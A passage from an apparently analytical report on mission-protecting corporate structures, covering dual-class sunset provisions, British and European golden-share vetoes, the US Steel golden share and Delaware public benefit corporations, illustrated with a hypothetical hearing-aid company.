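Founders with high-vote shares do not need anyone to reappoint them, so they can control a listed company for decades. Investors who dislike this often ask for a sunset, which converts the high-vote shares into ordinary ones. Suppose Fernhill had no trust and its founder used ten-vote shares to keep prices low. Once those shares converted, the other shareholders could elect directors who would raise prices.

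Dual-class stock used to be unusual. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 961 dual-class companies among the 9,343 that went public in the United States from 1980 to 2025, or 10.3%. In 2025 the figure was 37 of 90, or 41.1%, and among technology companies 15 of 31. The proportion varies from year to year (it was 22.2% in 2024) but has not been below 10% since 2006.

### What ends the special votes

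The simplest sunset provision ends the special votes on a fixed date. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, found periods from three years at the payments company EVO to twenty at the software company Workday, with seven and ten years the most common. Workday's founders were 71 and 46 when it listed in 2012, so they will be 91 and 66 when their special votes end.

A founder whose special voting rights expire on a fixed date may be able to postpone it by amending the charter, though simply holding on to the shares won't prevent the expiry. A founder with the board's support and most of the votes can pass the amendment unless the ordinary shareholders have a separate vote. A court may still object. A Delaware court found it coercive when the founder of Delphi Financial Group tried to use his high-vote shares to remove a clause that promised all shareholders the same price in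 a merger.

A second kind of sunset takes effect when the founder's holding drops below a set fraction of the company. The thresholds run from 5% to 25%, and just over half of them are 10%. How much a threshold matters depends on the number of votes per share. With ten votes per share, a founder loses the majority at 9.1% of the equity, so a 10% threshold ends control only slightly sooner, and a 5% threshold takes effect after the majority is already gone. With 100 votes per share, which Renaissance Capital reports that TerraForm Global gave one class of holders in 2015, about 1% of the equity is enough for a majority, so a 10% threshold ends control much sooner.

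Founders can avoid this sunset by keeping enough shares, which is what investors want them to do. But if the threshold counts only voting shares, the company can use non-voting shares to pay staff and buy other businesses. The founder's stake in the company then shrinks without triggering the sunset.

Other sunsets depend on the founder's death, incapacity or departure. A founder may avoid a departure rule by keeping a nominal job, and a narrow definition can make an incapacity rule almost useless. Lyft's charter treats founders as disabled only if they cannot do "any substantial gainful activity" because of a condition that is likely to kill them within a year or lasts at least a year. A founder too ill to run Lyft but well enough for light work would keep the extra votes.

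The media companies Viacom and CBS show what can happen when a controller is incapacitated. Sumner Redstone controlled both into his nineties, when he was reportedly unable to speak coherently. His daughter Shari and the two boards fought in court over her attempts to use his votes, and both chief executives eventually left.

Finally, high-vote shares may convert when the founder sells them, gives them away or leaves them to someone. Many charters make exceptions. Facebook and Snap, for example, let their founders pass high-vote shares to their heirs. A holding company can create another gap unless the transfer rule also covers the sale or inheritance of the holding company itself. Redstone's votes belonged to National Amusements, a company he owned, so his daughter could gain effective control of them without any Viacom or CBS shares changing hands.

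Fisch and Solomon cite a survey by the legal scholar Andrew Winden of 139 dual-class companies, some of which had more than one kind of sunset:

| What ends the special votes | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Founder's stake falls below a threshold | 48 |
| Founder dies, is incapacitated or leaves | 48 |
| Fixed date | About 25 |

Only two of these companies had a fixed expiry date before 2010, but 32% of those that listed in 2010 or later have one. In *Sticking around Too Long?*, Kim and Michaely (2019) found that 66.2% of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset, but only 6.4% had one based on time since listing. Their figure for fixed dates is probably lower because their data include more old companies.

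Kim and Michaely consider most sunsets ineffective because a controller can keep the special votes by not selling shares. Fisch and Solomon think this is an advantage of requiring a minimum stake, since a founder who wants control has to keep money at risk alongside everyone else. The two pairs are worried about different founders. A minimum stake restrains a founder who has sold most of the company and might now exploit it, but it does nothing about one who still owns 20% and has lost the ability to run it.

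### What happened when sunsets came due

Few sunsets had taken effect when Fisch and Solomon wrote. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, knew of three companies whose special votes had ended on a fixed date: Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse. Yelp had both a seven-year limit and a 10% threshold. It reached the threshold first, in September 2016, four years after listing, and its shares rose 2.6% that day. Some analysts expected takeover bids for companies that had lost this defence, but as of 2019 nobody had bought any of them.

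A founder can also give up the votes early. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, had shares with 70 votes each, enough to keep control with less than 3% of the equity. He voluntarily converted them into ordinary shares in 2018, when he was no longer chief executive.

Shareholders sometimes agree to remove a sunset. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, ended its high-vote shares once they fell below 10% of the total. In 2020, as founder Jeff Green's share sales brought that point closer, the board proposed replacing the threshold with a date five years away. The change needed a majority of the votes of shareholders unconnected with Green, and they approved it. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a challenge in 2022. A sunset can therefore last only as long as ordinary shareholders want to enforce it, and they may prefer to leave a founder in control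 if he has made them rich.

### How dual-class companies age

Researchers who study sunsets have mostly tested whether the stock market values dual-class companies less as they get older. They usually measure this with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compares American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. In the final version, which covers 1980 to 2019, dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q 14% higher than their matches at the end of the year in which they listed. The advantage then faded, and after about seven to nine years their valuations were lower than those of their matches. The early premium was concentrated in companies still managed by relatively young founders. The later fall was sharper where the gap between insiders'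 votes and their equity had widened.

Kim and Michaely studied 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and classed them as mature once they had been listed for 12 years. Young dual-class companies had a Q 9% higher than that of single-class companies, after adjustment for industry, year and company characteristics. As they matured, their Q fell by 10% more than that of single-class companies, which left the two groups about level. Profit margins, output per worker and the pace of innovation also declined more at the dual-class companies.

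The same study measured how share prices moved when companies changed structure, after adjusting for the rest of the market. When companies announced that they would create a high-vote class, young companies' shares rose by 3.5%, while mature companies' shares fell by 1.2%. When companies announced that they would abolish their high-vote shares, mature companies' share prices rose by 4.4%, while young companies' hardly moved.

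*Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, a 2018 speech by Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared dual-class companies with and without sunsets. His staff examined 157 that had listed over the previous 15 years, 71 with sunsets and 86 without. The two groups' valuations began to diverge two years after listing, and after seven or more years the companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to those with them. Jackson called the analysis preliminary, according to the accounting news site IAS Plus. The seven-year comparison could include only companies listed by early 2011, and Winden's survey suggests that very few of those had set a fixed date for their special voting shares to expire.

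In Ritter's data, dual-class companies had better returns than single-class ones, particularly in technology. From 1980 to 2024, the 309 dual-class technology companies beat shares of similar size and valuation by an average of 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Outside technology, the structure made little difference: dual-class companies trailed by 12.1 points and single-class ones by 13.8. These figures are consistent with the studies of ageing companies because they cover only the first three years, before the early premium has disappeared.

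All of this evidence is hard to interpret because founders choose their share structure. Founders of the most sought-after companies can insist on extra votes, so a high valuation may lead to dual-class stock rather than result from it. When investors' excitement fades, the valuation falls and the extra votes appear to be the cause. Kim and Michaely tried to account for this by following the same companies over time and by matching companies that had the same Q when they listed, and they still found the decline. Fading excitement alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these comparisons cannot show what an old dual-class company would be worth if it had adopted a sunset.

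### The case against permanent control

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that the benefits of a founder's control shrink over time while its dangers grow. They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists. But the founder's skills become less suited to the business as it changes, and founders who sell shares bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

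They do not expect controllers to correct this themselves, for the same reason that a controller with a small stake turns down a profitable sale. The record supports this expectation. Of the 373 dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's data that listed from 1994 to 2015, only 56 had switched to a single class. Cremers and colleagues found that about 20% switch within ten years of listing and that switching eventually becomes rarer as companies age.

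Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest protections other than a sunset for companies whose controllers hold very small stakes. Companies could disclose how far a controller can reduce their stake without losing control. Investors or regulators could insist on a minimum stake and examine changes made after listing that let the stake shrink further.

In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the two main American stock exchanges to refuse to list new dual-class companies whose special voting rights lasted more than seven years. Under the proposal, shareholders could extend these rights for up to seven years at a time, with each class voting separately and every share carrying one vote.

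### Objections to a fixed date

Some lawyers think sunsets solve no real problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* (2019) argues that companies and investors choose these terms freely, and that investors pay less for shares with fewer votes if they think the structure is harmful. Fisch and Solomon respond that the market may misprice these terms when a company lists. The price also doesn't reflect harm to people who own no shares, such as the employees caught up in Viacom's battles.

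But Fisch and Solomon do not support compulsory fixed dates either, because they regard any number of years as arbitrary. Seven years is far too long if the founder's plan is bad from the start, and too short for a company whose products take a decade to develop. Google was still successful under its founders 14 years after listing, and Facebook under its founder after six.

A known expiry date may also change how a founder behaves beforehand. The law professor John Coffee calls such a date a "sharp cliff". With two years of control left, a founder could take bigger risks, steer business opportunities to another company, or sell the controlling shares at a premium while they still carry extra votes. This is plausible, but three expired sunsets are too few to show that it happens often. A gradual decline in votes per share would remove much of the incentive.

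Letting shareholders vote on whether to extend a founder's extra votes may not help. Ordinary shareholders gain control by voting no, so they have an incentive to do so even if the founder is doing a good job. Also, the main reason for giving a founder extra votes is that investors cannot judge a long-term plan, and Fisch and Solomon doubt that the same investors will judge it much better seven years later. But the investors will have seven years of results by then, and Fisch and Solomon probably give this too little weight.

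Loyalty shares are an alternative with no expiry date. They give extra votes to anyone who holds them long enough, usually two years in France. In simulations that Fisch and Solomon cite, loyalty shares kept a founder who owned 20% to 30% of the equity in control. When the founder's stake had fallen to 3%, outside investors had a real chance to mount a challenge.

### Google's and Facebook's non-voting shares

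Google created its non-voting class to stop new shares from diluting its founders' votes. In 2012 it proposed giving every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they owned. It could then use non-voting shares to pay staff and buy companies.

Shareholders sued, and Google settled in 2013, agreeing to compensate the holders if the non-voting shares traded well below the voting ones over the first year. Google issued the shares in 2014, they did trade well below, and it paid more than $500 million. That payment is a rough measure of what investors thought a vote was worth, even though the founders could outvote them.

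Facebook proposed something similar in 2016, with two new non-voting shares for each existing share. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised to give away nearly all his shares during his lifetime. Under the plan, he could have given away the new shares, two-thirds of his holding, without losing any votes. The plan passed only because of Zuckerberg's own votes, and some other shareholders sued. Facebook dropped it in September 2017, days before he was due to testify.

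The lawsuit also left Zuckerberg free to pass his high-vote shares to his heirs, which, as Fisch and Solomon point out, the same package would have prevented. Under the package, ordinary shareholders would have accepted a founder who was harder to remove during his life in return for an end to his family's special votes at his death.

### When the votes protect a mission

The research measures losses to investors, which a mission guardian may cause by doing its job. If Fernhill's founder keeps hearing aids cheap, Fernhill's Q will be lower than that of a company that charges more. The findings about productivity and innovation matter more to a guardian, because a founder who runs the company badly will also make fewer good hearing aids.

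A sunset that protects investors from a bad controller also ends the mission's protection on a set date. If the Fernhill founder's votes expire after ten years, investors who want higher prices can wait. Managers who expect to answer to those investors in the eleventh year may start preparing in the ninth. As the date nears, the founder has an incentive to move the protection somewhere safer, such as a trust, while still holding enough votes to do it. This differs from the last-minute incentive that Fisch and Solomon describe.

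The right length for a sunset depends on who takes over. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that the founder permanently stops protecting the mission, and that whoever takes over would protect it with probability q. After t years the founder is still protecting it with probability (1 − h)^t. Expiry improves the mission's chances only once this has fallen below q, which happens when

t > ln q / ln(1 − h).

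If h is 5% and ordinary shareholders would have a 30% chance of protecting the mission, the founder's votes should last about 23 years. A ten-year sunset would cut the chance of protection from 60% to 30%. If the votes passed instead to a well-chosen trust with a 70% chance of protecting the mission, the founder should hand over after seven years. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it makes sense to end special votes when a founder dies or leaves if they are held for investors' benefit, but not if they are the mission's only protection. The mission may outlast the founder, so the charter should name a successor.

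A vote on renewal has a similar weakness, because ordinary shareholders could reject the special shares for effectively limiting their profits. An independent body could decide instead, but it would then be another guardian of the mission, and choosing its members would raise the same difficulties.

Most sunsets do not fit a purpose trust. Fernhill's trust owns none of the equity, so a minimum-stake requirement would end its right on the first day. A sunset tied to death or departure does not suit it either, because trustees who die or leave are replaced. That leaves a fixed date or no sunset. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose no expiry date for its trust's share, while the founders' share lapses if too few of them remain.

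A founder who keeps a large stake can still protect a company's mission after a sunset. In an interview on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and Kastiel put the stake that gives effective control of a single-class company at about 30% of the shares. A founder at that level may also escape the duties that controllers owe other shareholders in Delaware, where a holder with less than a third of the votes can no longer count as a controlling shareholder because of those shares alone (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Shareholder Voting Power*, 2026). But after the sunset, each new issue of voting shares dilutes the founder's stake as it does any other shareholder's.

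## Government golden shares: vetoes that lapsed, were waived or were struck down

Governments that sell state companies often want both investors' money and a lasting say over who controls the business. From the early 1980s, British ministers therefore kept one golden share, officially a "special share", in many of the companies they sold. Issuing new ordinary shares cannot dilute it.

The golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other British airports, was typical. BAA's articles of association (the British equivalent of a charter) barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the voting shares, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003). This cap stopped a buyer from taking control. BAA also needed the government's consent to wind itself up or dispose of an airport, so the government could stop its owners from selling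 the airports one by one. Some defence companies' articles add limits on foreign directors. At BAE Systems, the chief executive and most of the directors must be British.

A cap is weak on its own because shareholders can amend the articles with a 75% vote. The carmaker Jaguar also had a 15% cap, but under its golden share any amendment needed a minister's written consent as well as the shareholder vote.

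Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, lists 32 special shares that had ended since 1980 and 26 that the government still held in July 2000. The minister who supplied the list warned that it might be incomplete. Twenty-two of the shares that had ended were in regional electricity and water companies.

According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), companies normally redeemed (bought back and cancelled) a special share only at the government's request. Some companies' articles of association set a date instead. Enterprise Oil had to redeem its share at the end of 1988, unless certain circumstances allowed the government to choose a later date. Jaguar had to redeem its share on 31 December 1990.

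### Jaguar: a veto close to its expiry date

Jaguar's share was meant to protect the company from unwelcome bids "in its formative years", a minister said in Hansard (1986). On 31 October 1989, 14 months before the share was due to expire, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that he would consent to removing the cap if 75% of the shareholders voted for it. Within days Ford offered $2.38 billion for Jaguar. General Motors, the other likely bidder, stayed out and said that Ford's price "could not be justified", according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989).

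Ridley told Parliament (Hansard, 1989) that Jaguar was already talking to possible partners, and that nobody could bargain sensibly while guessing what he would do. Bryan Gould, for the opposition, asked why he hadn't used the share to get promises from the bidders "while he still had a negotiating card in his hand". Ridley answered that the board should decide what was best for the company, and that he would soon have no card to play. He added that the share had never given the government control over where Jaguar built cars or did its research.

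A bidder facing a temporary veto will give up no more than the delay would cost it. If owning Jaguar a year earlier was worth £50 million to Ford (an invented figure), the government could extract at most about £58 million in concessions by threatening to block the purchase for the remaining 14 months. A government whose share has an expiry date therefore loses bargaining power well before that date.

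But Ridley probably gave up more than he had to. Two large companies were interested, and each had to fear that the other would reach an agreement during the wait. That fear could have mattered much more to them than the delay. Gould was not consistent either. In September he had written to Ridley suggesting that it might be better to settle the matter soon than to leave it uncertain until the share expired.

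### Britoil: a takeover despite the share

When the government privatised the oil company Britoil in 1982, it kept a stronger golden share that let it replace the whole board. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, called it "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable. BP nevertheless owned about 80% of the ordinary shares by February 1988, although the government could still have denied it control of the board.

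Lawson, by then chancellor, traded the veto for promises. In a statement recorded in Hansard (1988), he said that the government did not intend to use the share as long as BP kept its assurances. These included:

- raising the recoverable reserves of Britoil's North Sea fields by at least 5%
- spending £300 million to £325 million a year on exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for the two companies in 1988
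- running the combined British business from Glasgow, with no fall in total staff there and in Aberdeen as a result of the takeover
- agreeing the choice of Britoil's chairman, and of most of its other non-executive directors, with the government

The opposition said that the share was supposed to guarantee Britoil's independence, and in 1982 ministers had spoken of protecting that independence. Lawson replied that the share was meant to keep out unacceptable owners, and that BP was acceptable. The government had made statements that supported each reading. If the holder of a veto has never settled what it is for, the holder can abandon its original purpose and still claim to have honoured it.

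The government kept the share for two more years to enforce BP's promises, then announced in July 1990 that it would redeem it. It said BP had done what it promised (Hansard, 1990). Reserves were up 24.5%, BP expected to spend £310 million on exploration that year, and its exploration business had a net gain of just over 500 jobs. Parliament's energy committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being, and was not convinced that BP had acted in the spirit of its promises on Scottish employment. The opposition objected that BP's total of 87 wells included some on land it had sold. The minister, Peter Morrison, answered that those wells would still be drilled.

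The assurances seem to have produced benefits, though higher oil prices and good luck may account for some of them. But the assurances were much narrower than the power the government gave up in exchange. When Morrison was asked what would happen if drilling fell after 1990, he said BP would be free to operate like any other oil company.

One clause did prevent the government from selling the share to BP, which would have been a worse outcome. Only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, could hold the share, as an answer in Hansard (1990) confirms.

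### Defeat in the European Court of Justice

The European Union's treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. The European Commission, which enforces the treaties, argued that golden shares broke this rule by discouraging investors from other countries, and it won most of its early cases.

| Government and year of ruling | Powers it held | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
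| Portugal, 2002 | Limits on foreign shareholders, and approval of stakes above 10%, in privatised companies | Lost, because it treated foreigners worse and could not rely on its own financial interests |
| France, 2002 | Approval of large stakes in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine | Lost, because it gave no criteria for its decisions |
| Belgium, 2002 | Power to oppose the disposal of gas pipelines and other strategic assets | Won |
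| Spain, 2003 | Prior approval of mergers, break-ups and some sales at five companies | Lost, because officials had too much discretion |
| United Kingdom, 2003 | BAA's 15% cap and the consent rights | Lost, after offering no public-interest reason |
| Germany, 2007 | Voting cap, blocking right and board seats at Volkswagen | Lost, because it could not explain why it needed them |

The European Court of Justice accepted that a government may keep some influence over a company that provides an essential service. But the power must serve an overriding public interest, such as keeping fuel available in a crisis, and go no further than that interest requires. It must also treat investors of every nationality alike. In practice, companies must be able to find out in advance when the government might object and to challenge an objection in court.

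In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the powers were narrow and had fixed deadlines. The companies had to notify the energy minister before disposing of strategic assets, but they did not need prior approval. The minister then had 21 days to object. Two non-voting government representatives also attended board meetings. If they thought a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The decision became final unless the minister annulled it within another eight working days. The minister had to give written reasons for any intervention, and the courts could review it. Belgium had never used these powers when the Commission first complained in 1998.

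British policy was almost the opposite. In Hansard (1995), a minister said it was "not possible to define in advance the circumstances" in which the government would use its special shares. That vagueness helps the holder of a veto, because bidders who can't predict its decision may stay away, but the court objected to it in the French case.

The European Court of Justice's *The Advocate General Proposes That the Court of Justice Should Dismiss the Action* (2003) reports that the court's adviser recommended a ruling in Spain's favour, partly because Spain's powers were due to expire. The judges ruled against Spain, holding that a ten-year limit did not make an unlawful power lawful. Britain also lost, after arguing that BAA's articles were a matter of private company law. It changed the articles in 2004, and a group led by the Spanish construction company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

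Governments could still save part of a protection, as Germany did at Volkswagen. A special law capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required an 80% majority for decisions that normally need 75%, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with its 20% of the shares. The European Court of Justice condemned these two rules in combination (*The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital*, 2007). Germany repealed the cap and the guaranteed board seats but kept the 80% requirement. The Commission sued again and asked for daily fines of about $365,000, according to Courthouse News. It lost in 2013, and Lower Saxony kept its power to block decisions (*EU Top Court Holds Up State's Say In Volkswagen*).

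Portugal is a rare example of a government openly using a golden share against the shareholders. In June 2010 about 74% of the votes at Portugal Telecom favoured selling its stake in the Brazilian mobile company Vivo to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion, but the government vetoed the sale. The European court ruled against the golden shares eight days later. Portugal Telecom still agreed to sell before the end of July, for €7.5 billion, so the veto seems to have raised the price by €350 million.

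### Golden shares still in force

After the BAA ruling, The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* warned that golden shares in 24 other British companies might also be lost. Those in BAE Systems and the aircraft-engine maker Rolls-Royce survived. EU law gives governments more freedom over arms production, and Britain has since left the EU. BAE's articles of association bar any foreign investor from holding more than 15% of the votes.

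Even these protections have become looser, though the government kept its share throughout. The two companies once had limits on total foreign ownership as well, which Ridley raised in August 1989 after agreement with the European Commission, according to Hansard (1989). British Aerospace (now BAE) had been asking for a higher limit since 1985.

Britain also depends less on these shares than it used to. The law firm Keystone Law argues that the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers intervene in sensitive deals, makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances. A golden share can still cover matters other than acquisitions, such as the nationality of directors.

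China has used small stakes in technology companies to similar effect. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, but the seat lets officials see the company's plans before it carries them out. State investors have bought similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. The companies also depend on the government for their licences, so it is hard to tell how much influence the stakes add.

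### US Steel since June 2025

In June 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for about $15 billion, on condition that the American government received a golden share. Under US Steel's charter, Trump or someone he chooses exercises the share's main powers while he is president. After that, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The president can stop US Steel from moving jobs overseas, closing or idling plants, or abandoning planned investments under most conditions, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The company also needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, and the government appoints one director. These powers go much further than those of most British golden shares, which protected ownership and left managers to run the plants.

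The best-known intervention came three months after the deal. US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, Illinois, but to keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that the government would use its veto. US Steel dropped the plan, so the government did not need to use it.

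In 2026 the share became a factor in pay talks with the United Steelworkers union, which had opposed both the takeover and the golden share. The labour-law professor Alvin Velazquez told Bloomberg Law (in an article republished by Portside) that the veto gave the union job protections that it would normally have had to bargain for. But the veto does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Velazquez called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by support for unions. By late November the union was recommending a contract to its members. The World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026) urged them to vote it down.

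US Steel is also investing as it promised. In June 2026 it announced up to $2.5 billion of upgrades to its Mon Valley plants in Pennsylvania, part of an $11 billion commitment through 2028 (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley*). This does not show that the veto caused the investment, because Nippon offered large investments to win approval for the deal and may have wanted to modernise the plants anyway. A clearer test would be a fall in steel demand that made the investments unprofitable, since the veto would then be most useful to workers in the short run and most expensive for the company.

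### Vetoes that leave no record

A count of golden share vetoes misses any proposal that nobody dared to make, a problem that Aghion and Tirole raised. In February 2000 a British minister knew of only three uses of golden shares in the previous year, across 25 companies. All three were consents to restructurings that the companies had requested (Hansard, 2000).

Recorded bids understate how often a golden share deters buyers. Suppose ten companies would like to buy a protected firm. Eight expect the government to refuse, so they never bid. The other two expect it to give way, and it does. Judged by the recorded bids alone, the share failed both times, even though it stopped eight of the ten buyers. BP's bid for Britoil is on record because BP correctly judged that the government would accept it.

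The events that follow the end of a golden share are better evidence. The special shares in the twelve regional electricity companies of England and Wales expired in March 1995, and buyers took over most of the companies within about two years. That suggests the shares had been holding bidders back, although the companies were also rich in cash and a few bids might have come anyway. BAA's share price, by contrast, rose less than 2% on the day the court ruled against its golden share. Either investors did not think the golden share was blocking a valuable bid, or they had expected the ruling since the adviser's opinion three months earlier.

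### A golden share for a private guardian

The British government gave up its vetoes over Jaguar and Britoil for political reasons. Ridley believed that shareholders should decide, and Lawson wanted investment in Scotland. Neither company could put pressure on the government by running short of cash, because the government did not need their money. A private trust with one purpose has fewer reasons to trade its veto for something else, but it may rely on the company for its budget and nearly all its information. It also has no other powers to fall back on, whereas ministers who give up a golden share can still pass a law.

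The European rulings probably do not threaten private trusts, because they concern restrictions that a state imposes. Belgium's rules are still a useful model for those trusts. Requiring a guardian to meet deadlines and give written reasons would address Ridley's complaint about uncertainty, and investors would pay more for shares in a company whose guardian was predictable.

Fernhill, the hypothetical hearing-aid company, would have to be careful about copying the Belgian timetable, under which a decision stood if the minister did nothing. If Fernhill's trust had 21 days to object to a sale, and two of its five trustees had left while a third was ill, the sale could go through because the trust had failed to meet. A ministry has permanent staff to prevent that. A small trust should insist that silence counts as refusal, at least for a sale of the whole company. It could also copy the Britoil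 clause that limited who could hold the share.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes a golden share for AI developers to give the public more direct control. A perpetual purpose trust would hold the share, under a committee either chosen by lot to represent the public or elected by stakeholders. The paper defines a golden share as one "able to outvote all other shares", which makes it stronger than a veto over a few listed decisions. Britoil's share, with its power to replace the board, is the closest British precedent.

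Choosing the committee by lot would prevent managers or anyone else at the company from picking sympathetic members. But the members would know little about AI at first and would depend on whoever briefed them, so they would need their own advisers and a right to see the company's records. Elected members might know more, but if staff and investors could vote as stakeholders, people with a financial interest in the company would help choose the committee meant to oversee it.

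The developer would also have to agree to issue the share, or a government would have to require it. Britain could create its golden shares easily because it owned the companies outright and wrote their articles of association before selling them. An AI developer that already has investors would need them to vote for a charter amendment that lets an outside committee overrule them.

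## Benefit corporations: how a legal duty to a mission is added, enforced and removed

A public benefit corporation (PBC) writes its mission into its directors' duties, without giving anyone outside the company a veto. Maryland passed the first American law for such companies in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. By the end of 2023, 42 states and the District of Columbia had such a law, according to *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic both operate through Delaware PBCs.

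### What the Delaware law requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than the stockholders qualifies. Fernhill, the hypothetical hearing-aid company, could promise "hearing aids that people on low incomes can afford", but it could instead promise only "better hearing", which would not rule out tripling its prices.

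The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law doesn't set how much weight each one gets. If higher prices would add $500 million to Fernhill's value but leave 100,000 customers unable to afford its hearing aids, well-informed directors could lawfully decide either way.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. But the board chooses the standards, the company need not publish the statement, and the PBC provisions set no penalty for failing to report. A charter can require more, such as yearly public reports or certification by an outside body.

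### Who can sue

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. If Fernhill were worth $1 billion, its stockholders would need $20 million of shares to sue while it was private and $2 million once it was listed.

The people the mission is meant to help have no such right. Under the statute, directors do not owe anyone a duty on the basis of that person's interest in the public benefit. A customer who can no longer afford a Fernhill hearing aid has no claim, and neither does a charity that speaks for such customers. The PBC provisions also give state officials no role in enforcing the balance. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI had power over it because its parent was a charity.

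Fernhill's trust could not sue either. It elects three of the five directors, but its 100 Class T shares are only 0.001% of the total. The trust doesn't need a lawsuit while its directors are a majority, but it might if the board grew and they were outvoted. Since the rule depends on the number of shares and not their value, the founders could have given the trust 205,000 Class T shares, or just over 2%, without reducing anyone's dividends. A financing round that sold 20% of the enlarged company would then cut the trust's holding to 1.6%, so the trust would also need a right to more shares to stay above 2%.

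Stockholders who own enough shares to sue have little reason to do so for the mission's sake. They would pay the legal costs, and winning might lower the value of their shares.

A lawsuit would also be hard to win. The law treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest, so a Fernhill director with $10 million of shares can vote for higher prices and still count as disinterested.

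By default, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the three interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so an ordinary charter clause can protect them from paying damages. A company could make the duty stricter in its charter, but it might then struggle to recruit directors.

### How the vote to join and leave has changed

Delaware at first made it very hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), but it has since made it much easier to become one or to stop being one.

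| Rules adopted in | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 90% | Two-thirds |
| 2015 | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| 2020 | Majority | Majority |

These are percentages of all shares entitled to vote, except that the original 90% applied to each class of stock, according to Wilson Sonsini's *2020 Delaware Statutory Amendments Reduce Barriers to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2020). Stockholders who objected to a conversion could also demand appraisal, which required the company to buy their shares at a price a court considered fair. The law firm Cooley suggests in *Corporation converts to PBC* (2021) that lawmakers made conversion so hard partly because a PBC's board may put the public benefit ahead of its shareholders.

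The reason for easing the rules in 2020 had more to do with investors' ability to sell. According to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), the two-thirds rule had discouraged companies from becoming PBCs because investors worried that it would limit their ways of selling. The amendments made the status less binding, and so more attractive to investors, by removing that rule and the special appraisal rights.

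### How a company leaves today

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can give up that status by amending its charter to delete the public benefit. The board and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve the amendment.

Suppose Fernhill's founders and staff own 40% of the common shares and want to keep the status, while investors own 60% and want to end it. Under the two-thirds rule the founders and staff could have blocked the change, but now they would lose. Abstentions still help the founders and staff, because if holders of only 80% of the shares vote, the investors need 62.5% of the votes cast.

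The trust's directors can block the amendment while they are a majority of the board. If they lose that majority, the trust probably has no class vote on the amendment, because the public benefit belongs to the whole company, not to Class T. The founders could fix this by requiring the trust's consent to any change in the benefit, including one made through a merger or conversion.

Few listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) have protected that status in their charters. Dammann found 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. Only four required a supermajority to give up PBC status, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of their charters. Nine had dual-class stock, which protects the mission as long as the founders support it. None made it easier for shareholders to sue.

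Dammann thinks inexperienced lawyers may be partly responsible, because most of the law firms involved had taken only one PBC public, and companies with more experienced advisers had stronger protections. But lawyers who wrote a supermajority rule for one part of a charter could easily have extended it to another. A simpler explanation is that investors or founders wanted to be able to drop PBC status.

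A company can also drop its mission while remaining a benefit corporation. It can replace a precise benefit with a vague one, or its directors can give profit more weight each year without a vote. Dammann warns that pressure from investors may lead directors to do so.

### Etsy and B Corp certification

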